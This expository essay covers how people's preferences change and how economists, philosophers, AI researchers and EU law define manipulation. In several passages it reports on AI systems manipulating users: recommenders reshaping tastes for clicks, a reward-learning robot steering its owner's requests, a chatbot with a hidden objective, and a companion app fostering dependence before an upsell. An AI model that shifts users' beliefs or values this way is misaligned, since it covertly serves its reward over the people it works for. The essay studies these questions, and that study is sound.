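# Preference malleability and AI manipulation and persuasion

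## Preferences, beliefs and identities, and what it means for them to change

Preference malleability is the degree to which context, experience or other people can change what a person prefers. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied it for decades. It now also concerns AI researchers, because people form some of their tastes and opinions while using recommender systems and chatbots. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that most work on aligning AI systems with human preferences treats those preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy, even though the same systems help shape them.

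People form many of their preferences on the spot, and others drift with age, company and habit. Yet discussions of manipulation often assume that a person has settled preferences and beliefs, which a manipulator overrides by some means other than the person's own assessment of reasons. (Persuasion, by contrast, gives the person reasons or information to inspect and reject.) This raises the question of what manipulation means when there is no settled preference to override.

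### Terms

A belief is something a person takes to be true, with some degree of confidence. A preference is a ranking of options, or the weights a person gives to the options' features when choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y", where "subjective" means that they belong to someone. A preference therefore compares at least two things, whereas a desire has a single object. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences from beliefs by their function, which for beliefs is to describe how the world is, while preferences and desires aim at how it ought to be.

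An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something, such as a policy, a person or an object, with some degree of favor or disfavor. Researchers usually measure it with a survey question. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) follow this standard definition in *Attitudes* and deliberately leave stability out of it. Someone may remember liking strawberry ice cream, or may form a judgment of it when the dessert menu arrives, and both count as attitudes.

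Values and group identities are broader. A value is an abstract, long-lasting goal, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations. A group identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group, with the norms and interests that come with it. Kanwal and Tran treat both as layers of preference beneath short-term wants and practical goals. Keeping the terms separate is useful, though, because a person can change her mind about a policy without changing her values or her sense of who she is.

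### A vote on a housing project

Suppose that a resident has to vote on a new housing project in her neighborhood. She cares about two things. If the project brings rents down, that is worth 10 to her, and she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it will. She is also sure that the building will cost her some quiet, which is worth 5, and she gives that loss its full weight of 1. The project's score is

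0.4 × 10 − 1 × 5 = −1

and, since the score is below zero, she votes no.

Now suppose someone shows her evidence from other cities, and her belief that rents will fall increases from 0.4 to 0.6. The score becomes 0.6 × 10 − 5 = +1, and she votes yes. Alternatively, suppose her belief stays at 0.4 but she comes to care less about quiet, so its weight drops from 1 to 0.7. The score is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = +0.5, and she again votes yes. An observer would see the same switch in both cases, although the first comes from a change in what she expects the project to do and the second from a change in what she wants from her neighborhood.

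The word "preference" can obscure this difference, because her ranking of the two options, build or don't build, flips either way, while her weights change only in the weight route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes separate models for preference changes that follow from changes in belief and for changes in a person's basic evaluations.

The arithmetic resembles a model that the psychologist Martin Fishbein proposed in 1963. AURA Lab's *Expectancy Value Theory* describes a person's attitude toward an object in this model as depending on their beliefs about its attributes, each weighted by how they evaluate that attribute. Real voters don't calculate this way, and the numbers are invented, but they illustrate how small a change in belief or weight can turn a vote. A voter who gives quiet full weight votes yes if the belief is above 0.5, and one whose belief is at 0.4 votes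 yes if the weight on quiet is below 0.8.

It matters whether the resident changed her belief about rents or the weight she gives to quiet. If the project goes up and rents stay high, she has a reason to take back her new belief, but no rent statistics could show that she now cares too little about quiet. The new weight will also affect other decisions, such as those about a late-night bar or a wider road, where the rent forecast is irrelevant.

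A group identity could also change her vote. She may own her flat and belong to a tenants' association, and which of these she has in mind when she votes can affect what she counts as a gain or a loss.

### Why a survey answer does not settle it

A pollster who asks the resident to rate the project from 0 to 10 learns the overall score but not its parts. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, give an example from the 2016 US presidential election, when voters faced the question of whether to deport some or all of the country's estimated eleven million unauthorized immigrants. Citizens who think immigrants are likely to be criminals tend to favor deportation, while those who think immigrants take poorly paid jobs that nobody else will fill tend to oppose it. Much of the variation in the answers comes from what people believe about immigrants, even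 though the question appears to be about what people want.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, arguing in 1977 that stable preferences could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, given changes in prices, income and information. On that view, only the belief route exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that children's favorite activities change as they grow up, and that it would be strange to hold that only their beliefs about the activities have changed. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, also rejects this view and offers a formal model in which preferences can change with no measurable change in belief.

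Observing people's choices instead of asking about their preferences does not solve this problem. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and recommender systems make much the same inference when they learn from clicks. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that an observer cannot infer both how rational a person is and what they prefer from behavior without assumptions about how people ought to choose. A resident might vote no because she treasures quiet or because she has misjudged her own interests. The practical remedy is to measure her beliefs and preferences separately, by asking how likely she thinks lower rents are and how much quiet she would trade for them, but this assumes that her answers are stable.

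### Noise, construction and lasting change

Suppose the resident rates the project 4 out of 10 in March and 7 in September. She may have misread the scale one of those times, in which case the difference is measurement error. She may have had no ready opinion and formed one each time from whatever was on her mind. Or she may have changed her mind for good.

Statisticians have a way of estimating the noise. They define the reliability of a question as the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people and not random error. If the same people answer the same question in two surveys, then

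observed correlation = reliability × true stability

where true stability is the correlation between what people really thought at the two times. An observed correlation of 0.56 seems to show a good deal of change. If the question has a reliability of 0.7, however, the true stability is 0.56 ÷ 0.7 = 0.8.

Researchers need at least three rounds of interviews to find the reliability. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) uses the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Real change builds up over time but random error does not, so only real change should make answers four years apart agree less than answers two years apart. If each two-year correlation is 0.56 and the four-year correlation is 0.448, the reliability is (0.56 × 0.56) ÷ 0.448 = 0.7. The method assumes that errors are unrelated to people's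 true views and to each other, that reliability is the same in every round, and that opinions in 2006 affect those in 2010 only through those in 2008.

Using this method, Hout and Hastings found a mean reliability of 0.88 for questions of fact, 0.69 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. Reliability also varied widely by topic, averaging 0.80 for questions about sex and sexuality but only 0.52 for questions about race. In *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Antoun and Cernat (2026) found a comparable gap in household surveys from seven countries, with reliability of about 0.94 for factual items and 0.77 for self-assessments such as life satisfaction.

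The formula has two limits. It measures stability as a correlation, which reflects whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so the correlation would still be perfect if everyone in town warmed to the project by two points. It also counts as error anything that is gone by the next interview, so an opinion that a person sincerely held for one afternoon is treated the same as a mistake in writing down the answer.

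Such short-lived opinions are the subject of a large literature on constructed preferences, which people form when a choice or a question comes up. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose each bet about equally often, but when they had to name their lowest selling price for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. They paid more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when setting a price.

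The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit this finding but reproduced it. Other researchers later eliminated the effect in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. None of those conditions are present when people vote on a housing project.

*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to a critic of this literature, argues that constructed preferences can be stable. In the housing case, a resident who works out her view afresh each time from the same beliefs and weights will keep arriving at the same answer. Her answer may change if the question, or whoever is asking it, changes those beliefs or weights.

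Researchers can test for this by repeating a question after a delay, rewording it or changing the order of the options. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend such tests for the ratings that companies use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method in which a chatbot learns from people's judgments of its answers. They separate constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. They also note that repeating a question would not reveal when raters interpret it differently. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped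 for 18.6% of prompts, whereas pure noise should have largely averaged out.

A change in someone's answer is lasting if it persists after a delay and in a different context. Lasting change may be less common than shifts in survey answers suggest. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 attitude and behavior items and found a complex pattern that was, on the whole, closer to settled dispositions than to people actively updating their views.

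### Reading the size of an effect

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance either to a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or to a control group that gets something neutral. The groups start out alike on average, and noise and the day's news affect both, so if their averages later differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment caused the difference. Because this difference is an average, a shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 while the rest stayed put.

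For votes and other yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report percentage points: if 45% of the control group and 50% of the treated group vote yes, the effect is 5 points. For ratings, they often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the answers are, to compare studies that use different scales. A shift of 5 on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25 is an effect of 0.2 SD. The same SD effect can mean different changes in percentage points. If opinions on a project follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD changes about 8 votes in 100 in a town that is evenly split, but about 4 in a town where only a tenth support the project. Noise in the answers also makes SD effects look smaller, because it increases the spread without moving the average. If 30% of the variance in answers is noise (a reliability of 0.7), a true shift of 0.24 SD is measured as about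 0.20.

Persistence is the share of an effect that remains at a later measurement. Without measuring it, researchers can mistake a constructed preference for a lasting change. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate the desirability of job features, such as salary and commute, then to choose between two job offers and rate the features again. When the students made their choice, their ratings had shifted in favor of the chosen job. A week later the ratings were back near their starting level, and in a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift receded within 15 minutes.

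The weights students gave to the features changed less evenly. On a scale from 0 to 8, the weight on the chosen job's advantages rose only slightly, from 5.7 to 5.9, and fell to 5.16 a week later. The weight on its drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.57, a very large drop of about 1.07 SD (the initial SD was 1.06). A week later it was 4.75, so about 84% of the drop remained, and the small recovery was not statistically significant. The figure is rough because the sample was tiny and there was no control group that rated the features without choosing a job. The weight on the advantages also ended below where it began, so part of the remaining drop may be unrelated to the choice. Still, the drawbacks correspond to lost quiet in the housing vote, and students were still discounting them a week after an imaginary choice.

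## What models of manipulation assume about the person being influenced

The students in the job-offer experiment changed how much they cared about a job's drawbacks simply by making a choice, with nobody trying to influence them. Anyone who wants to show that an advertiser or a chatbot manipulated a person therefore needs a baseline, a preference or choice against which to measure the influence. Economists, philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers have picked different baselines, and most of them assume that some part of the person does not change.

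### Economic models

In the best-known economic model of persuasion, the person being influenced changes her beliefs but not her preferences. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask when one person can gain from choosing what evidence another sees, even if the other is fully rational and knows the evidence is being chosen. In their example, a judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether the defendant is guilty or not. Both initially believe the chance of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but has to report the results honestly.

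Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits them all if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30 if the investigation always finds the truth. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 then has a 0.5 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She acquits the other 40, whom she knows to be innocent. Bayes's rule constrains the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to her initial belief (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3).

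The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still can't do better than follow its results. She also gains nothing from it. She gets 70 verdicts right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Because her payoffs are fixed, we can measure how much worse she does under the prosecutor's choice of tests than under a full investigation. The difference is 30 wrongful convictions. But the model doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and Kamenica and Gentzkow use both words for what the prosecutor does.

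They also rule out any influence on the judge's payoffs. Suppose the prosecutor could make the judge value convicting a guilty person 7/3 times as much as acquitting an innocent one. The judge would then convict at a 0.3 chance of guilt, and the prosecutor would get all 100 convictions without presenting any evidence. By her old values, the judge is worse off, because she gets 30 verdicts right instead of 70. By her new values, convicting everyone is as good as acquitting everyone, since 30 × 7/3 = 70. Whether the prosecutor has harmed her depends on which values one uses, and the model gives no way to choose.

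Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply their model to sellers who offer free trials, which let a customer learn how well a product suits her. She might learn that from a month of free streaming, but she might also form a habit she didn't have before.

Stigler and Becker, the economists who defended stable tastes in 1977, explained such cases as changes in skill. In their account, someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each further hour brings more enjoyment, while her underlying taste for that enjoyment stays the same. Economists who take this approach must look for a change in prices, skills or information before they attribute a change in behavior to taste. But they can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change of skill, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against the view.

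Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets, workplaces and other institutions shape the tastes and values of the people who live with them. If he is right, economists can't simply judge an institution by how well it satisfies people's preferences, because the institution helped produce them.

### Philosophical accounts

Philosophers have mostly studied how an influence works, and less how far it moves someone, so several of their accounts don't need a prior "true" preference. Suppose a neighborhood app earns money if the housing project from the previous section goes ahead. Every evening for a month, it shows the resident real photos of families waiting for a home, because such photos won votes in tests on other users. Her belief about rents stays at 0.4, but the weight she gives to quiet falls from 1 to 0.7, and she votes yes.

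Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. By this definition, the app manipulates the resident if she doesn't know why the photos appear and if they exploit a weakness, such as a tendency to feel guilty late in the evening. Applying the definition doesn't require establishing that 1 was her true weight on quiet, but it does require deciding what counts as a weakness, and a person who thinks compassion is a good reason to put up with noise won't see one here. If the app labels the photos as paid for by the developer, the influence is no longer hidden and so isn't manipulation under this definition, even if her weight on quiet falls just as far. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a set of proposed legal definitions, treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation,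 but one that can sometimes backfire.

Other philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. They treat the person's ability to reason as fixed, and the manipulator gets around it. The photos would be manipulative if they worked by wearing the resident down, and acceptable if they reminded her of something she has reason to consider. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that is awkward for this view. Graphic pictures of the harms of smoking can change minds without adding any information, yet they don't clearly seem manipulative. The paper also describes a manipulator who wants to keep you off a plane and uses your own reasoning to do it, by telling you about recent crashes that really happened.

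Accounts of manipulation as trickery deal with the plane case better. On these accounts, the manipulator gives someone a faulty mental state, such as an exaggerated fear of flying. Beliefs can be checked against the facts, but the standard for preferences is much less clear, because a weight of 0.7 on quiet is faulty only compared with some better weight, either the one she had before or an ideal one. This account therefore has the greatest need for a "true" preference. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed using the influencer's own ideals as the standard: I manipulate you if I try to give you a desire that I think you shouldn't have. That works for a person with sincere views about how others should live, but a ranking algorithm has no obvious equivalent. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) draws a narrower line, between giving people reasons and deceiving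 them. The app would not count as manipulative by that test, because the photos are real.

Michael Klenk's account concerns only the influencer. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk argues that manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the other person. The app counts as manipulative because test results alone determined its choice of photos. The account requires neither secrecy nor a prior preference, so it still applies when preferences change. It also covers a great deal, including most advertising that companies refine by watching sales. A housing charity that showed the resident the same photos to inform her would not count as manipulating her, even if the effect on her were identical. This account seems the easiest of those here to apply to a system trained on clicks, provided "not caring" describes how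 the system selects its outputs and not a state of mind.

### AI research

Carroll and colleagues sort the possible definitions of AI manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to the reward. If a path runs from a recommendation, through the user's tastes, to the clicks that the developer rewards, the system has an incentive to change those tastes. The system may never act on this incentive, because of limited data or too little training. The time horizon also matters, since a recommender can't get anyone addicted with a single video but could with many.

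Intent is meant to separate systematic behavior from flukes. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending something if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. Under one test they discuss, the system must have had alternatives, and the action it took must have been at least as good as any other according to its own model of the world. This is hard to check in language models because nobody can simply read off their model of the world.

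Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. It remains unclear what a person has to know for influence not to be covert, since users may not know how a system was trained, how it picks its outputs, or even that it is there.

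The baseline becomes a problem for the fourth axis, harm. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues consider, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They reject the simplest way to apply this to preferences, which is to treat any significant change from how she was at the start as harm. They argue that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed.

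An alternative is to estimate the "natural shifts" a person would have gone through without the system. But that baseline could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and each would give a different estimate. The natural shift might also be toward extremism. Some researchers avoid these choices by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders math exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, and that it would be useless without influencing them.

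Preferences that change may also cause problems for the other axes. To diagram incentives, a researcher has to represent preferences and beliefs separately, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between them may not be clean.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that one can't know whether a recommender is doing a very good job or has changed its users so that it appears to. Recommenders learn preferences from clicks, but what people do also shapes what they come to prefer, and people tend to like what they see often. Suppose a music service finds that a new user clicks on half of the jazz and half of the folk songs it offers. It starts to offer mostly jazz, and after three months she clicks on 70% of it. The service may have discovered that she had always liked jazz more, or three months of jazz may have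 given her the taste, and the click records would be the same in both cases.

Developers can't treat a rise in user satisfaction as proof that a system serves people well. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, a forum post, gives the example of a cooking robot that learns what its owner wants and earns reward for providing it. If the robot can easily persuade its owner to order toast, it can avoid ever having to bake another cake.

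The assumption behind such systems is easiest to see in the mathematics that many of them use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach "preferentist", because it treats human values as preferences that a reward function can represent and an AI system should satisfy. Its most common model of human choice is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

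where P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is how much she expects to value it, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. So the model has room for mistakes, but U, her set of values, doesn't change over time.

Suppose a woman picks a quiet café over a lively one 80% of the time in spring and 20% of the time in fall, and a developer fits a single utility function U to all her choices. If half the choices come from each season, she picks the quiet café half the time overall, so the fitted model gives the two cafés the same value. Someone who had always been indifferent would get the same result, although this woman had a strong preference in each season and it reversed between them.

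Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways preferences change: people adapt to what is available, drift, learn, reflect, or deliberately take up a new way of life. They think developers can handle some of these changes by aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed. When the resident learns more about rents, for example, her new vote can count as the one she would have wanted all along. But if she comes to care less about quiet because she has adapted to a noisy street, the weight she now gives to quiet is no better or worse informed than the old one. They add that serving her current preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a system that does so may shift those preferences in undesirable ways.

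They also argue that standard methods treat preferences as "asocial", or independent of other people's preferences and of social norms, while many real preferences depend on both. A parent's concern for a child is one example. Developers can make one person's utility depend on another's, but that doesn't tell them whether a social influence was good or oppressive. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes this gap to the ranking format, which records that someone prefers A to B but not why. Such a system can't distinguish between two residents who rank the project the same way, even if one thought it over and the other gave in to pressure from neighbors.

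The criticism hasn't yet changed standard practice. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods of fine-tuning language models still treat preferences as static and the same for everyone.

### The EU AI Act

Legislators need a definition that a court can apply. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, began as a ban on subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament widened it to cover manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An organization breaks the rule only if it meets four conditions at once:

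1. It places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behavior of "a person or a group of persons". The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
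4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The text of the ban refers to behavior and decisions but never mentions preferences. Of the four axes, harm is essential, so a system that only changed someone's taste in music would be legal. Intent and covertness matter less than the word "purposefully" suggests. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the ban can apply even if no human meant to manipulate anyone. A system might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming the human feedback it learns from (here the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues). The ban also applies when people notice the influence but can't resist it.

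The third condition uses a counterfactual test, which compares what people decided with what they would have decided otherwise. This is better than comparing them with how they were at the start, because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. The Commission borrows the method from consumer law, under which regulators don't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behavior, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. For AI, regulators consider the average individual within the targeted group. If a system tailors its influence to one person, they can consider that person instead.

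What would have happened "otherwise" depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose an AI companion spends a year making a man emotionally dependent on it and then offers him an expensive upgrade. If the comparison starts at the offer, he would have bought the upgrade however the companion had worded it, but if it starts a year earlier, he probably wouldn't have. The article sets no starting point, though the Commission seems to favor the earlier one. It tells regulators to consider cumulative effects, accepts that harm from addiction-like behavior may take time to appear, and gives a companion app that makes users dependent as an example of psychological harm.

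The guidelines cover groups less fully than they seem to, because they treat a group as a collection of individuals with an average member, whose decision regulators can assess much as they would any consumer's. Suppose a system persuaded a tenants' association that good tenants always oppose new building. Members would then vote according to what they now thought their association stood for, and the average member would have changed along with everyone else. Regulators could still ask how the members would have voted before the campaign, but again only if they set the starting point early enough.

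Nobody has yet tested these questions in practice. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But about a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

### Definitions in laboratories

AI companies define manipulation for a different purpose, to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new category covers models manipulative enough that someone could misuse them to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Because the definition is based on what a model could do if misused, it applies before anyone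 is harmed. It refers to beliefs and behavior but, like the EU's article, leaves out what people want.

Academic researchers who run experiments need an outcome they can measure in one session. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and possible hidden incentives as they talked. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people without the interface.

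The baseline here is what participants said they believed shortly before the conversation. This is sensible, and random assignment controls for ordinary drift. But the result concerns only beliefs and doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what anyone valued. In pilot interviews for the study, Smith and colleagues had participants choose among topics on which they had expressed relatively low certainty, so some of the initial answers may have been opinions people formed when asked.

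### Two errors of a fixed baseline

A test that compares people with a fixed baseline can mistake ordinary learning for manipulation, for example by flagging the resident for changing her vote after reading accurate rent figures. It can also miss influence that changes the baseline itself. Franklin and colleagues try to avoid the first error by distinguishing permissible preference change from outright manipulation, but it is hard to design a test that avoids both errors.

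Suppose a regulator measures the resident's weight on quiet every month and investigates any drop of more than 0.05 since the previous month. An app that lowers the weight by 0.04 a month never triggers an investigation. After six months the weight is 0.76, and with her belief about rents still at 0.4, she votes yes. If the regulator instead measures the drop since January, it investigates in March. But it would also investigate a neighbor whose weight fell at the same rate because she got used to living in a city. An older baseline catches more gradual manipulation but also flags more ordinary changes in preference, and a more recent one does the reverse. Later sections cover criteria that don't rely on a fixed baseline and formal models in which preferences change.

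The usual defense of fixed preferences is that they are a good approximation over short periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for brief interactions that can be separated from their social context, and for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people generally know how to trade cost against quality. The defense is reasonable and fits Kiley and Vaisey's panel data, which on the whole pointed to settled dispositions.

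However, a short period isn't enough by itself. The casino players ranked the same two bets differently depending on whether they had to choose one or name a price for each, so they had no single ranking for anyone to change. Before using someone's first answer as a baseline, a researcher would need to check that the answer stays the same when the question is reworded and nobody has tried to influence the person in between.

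## How far tastes and values shift, and what AI conversation does to them

Psychologists and economists have found results that seem to conflict on how stable people's answers are. In laboratory experiments, answers often change within minutes when researchers change how they ask a question or what people think they just chose. In surveys that return to the same people after months or years, broad tastes and values change slowly. Most experiments on AI conversation resemble the older laboratory experiments, since they give people a questionnaire right after the chat.

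### Bets and prices

The casino players who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other showed the same reversal that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found in students in 1971. Of the 173 students, 127 later put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Grether and Plott suspected that people answered carelessly because nothing was at stake, so in their 1979 experiments one group made hypothetical decisions and another played for real money. When people chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time in the hypothetical group and 70% of the time in the real-money group. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was much rarer, at 11% and 13% of choices of the riskier bet. Careless mistakes should have been split more evenly between the two directions, so the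 pattern seems to come from the questions themselves.

Other experiments changed how much people were willing to pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the arbitrary number shifted the students' prices together but kept them in the same order.

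Later experiments found weaker effects. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which people say how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The anchor again pushed prices in the expected direction, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) had also found little or no anchoring with ordinary goods and lotteries. Anchors probably affect some prices, but a threefold difference looks exceptional.

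Maniadis, Tufano and List also calculated how far to trust a surprising first result. If 1 in 10 of the effects researchers test is real, and experiments detect 80% of the real effects and give a false positive for 5% of the nonexistent ones, then testing 1,000 effects produces 80 true positives from the 100 real effects and 45 false positives from the other 900. A positive result is therefore true with probability 80 ÷ 125 = 0.64. If a second team independently retests those 125 effects, it will get positive results again for an average of 64 real ones and 2.25 nonexistent ones, so an effect that tests positive twice is real with probability 64 ÷ 66.25, or about 0.97. The same arithmetic applies to the AI experiments, most of which are recent and fairly small.

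### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26% of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

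In a 2010 experiment by the same group, shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas in a supermarket did about as badly. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

Failing to report a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference. They may have had a mild one and forgotten it, or noticed the swap but felt awkward about contradicting the experimenter. A better test is whether the swap affects what people choose afterwards. In a study by Johansson and colleagues (2014), people who saw the same faces again were more likely to choose one they had originally rejected if a swap had led them to think they had picked it.

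The trick also works on political opinions. Before Sweden's 2010 general election, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 162 voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions, and secretly altered some of their answers to favor the other side. The voters noticed only 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of the voters accepted the altered overall score as their own.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such changes last. They gave 140 people a political survey, secretly reversed some of their answers, and asked them to confirm the answers. One group also had to give arguments for the positions they now appeared to hold. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who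 had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people replicated both findings. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the reversals, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

The shift lasted too long to be explained only by what was on people's minds that day, although some participants may have repeated an answer they remembered. Participants had only a false belief about their own earlier answer and, in one group, reasons they had made up themselves. Nobody had argued with them or told them anything new about the issues. An AI assistant that keeps notes on a user's opinions and reports them back wrongly could create similar conditions, but none of these experiments used one.

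### Liking what one has chosen

Real choices can also change preferences, but it took psychologists decades to show this properly. Jack Brehm (1956) asked women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, then choose one of two as a gift and rate the products again. They now rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel after giving up something attractive and relieve by thinking less of what they gave up.

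M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) pointed out that Brehm's method would produce this result even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a student rates the toaster and the lamp at 5 each, but the ratings are noisy and her true ratings are 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the lamp. She will probably choose the toaster. Her second ratings will on average be 5.5 and 4.5, so a 1-point gap appears between products she had rated the same. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, but didn't change it. The same objection applies to the job-offer experiment, in which students discounted a job's drawbacks after choosing it, and it could explain part of the drop that remained a week later.

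Researchers can correct for this by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. That group's two ratings also differ, but choosing can't be the cause because they haven't chosen yet. Only the extra difference among people who chose after the first rating and before the second counts as an effect of choosing. Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that controlled for the problem and found that choosing still changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations.

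Another solution is to make the choice carry no information. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) told people that the names of two vacation destinations would flash on a screen too fast to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen never showed the names. People still rated a destination higher after they thought they had picked it, but not when a computer had picked it. Sharot and colleagues (2012) later found that ordinary choices between destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later.

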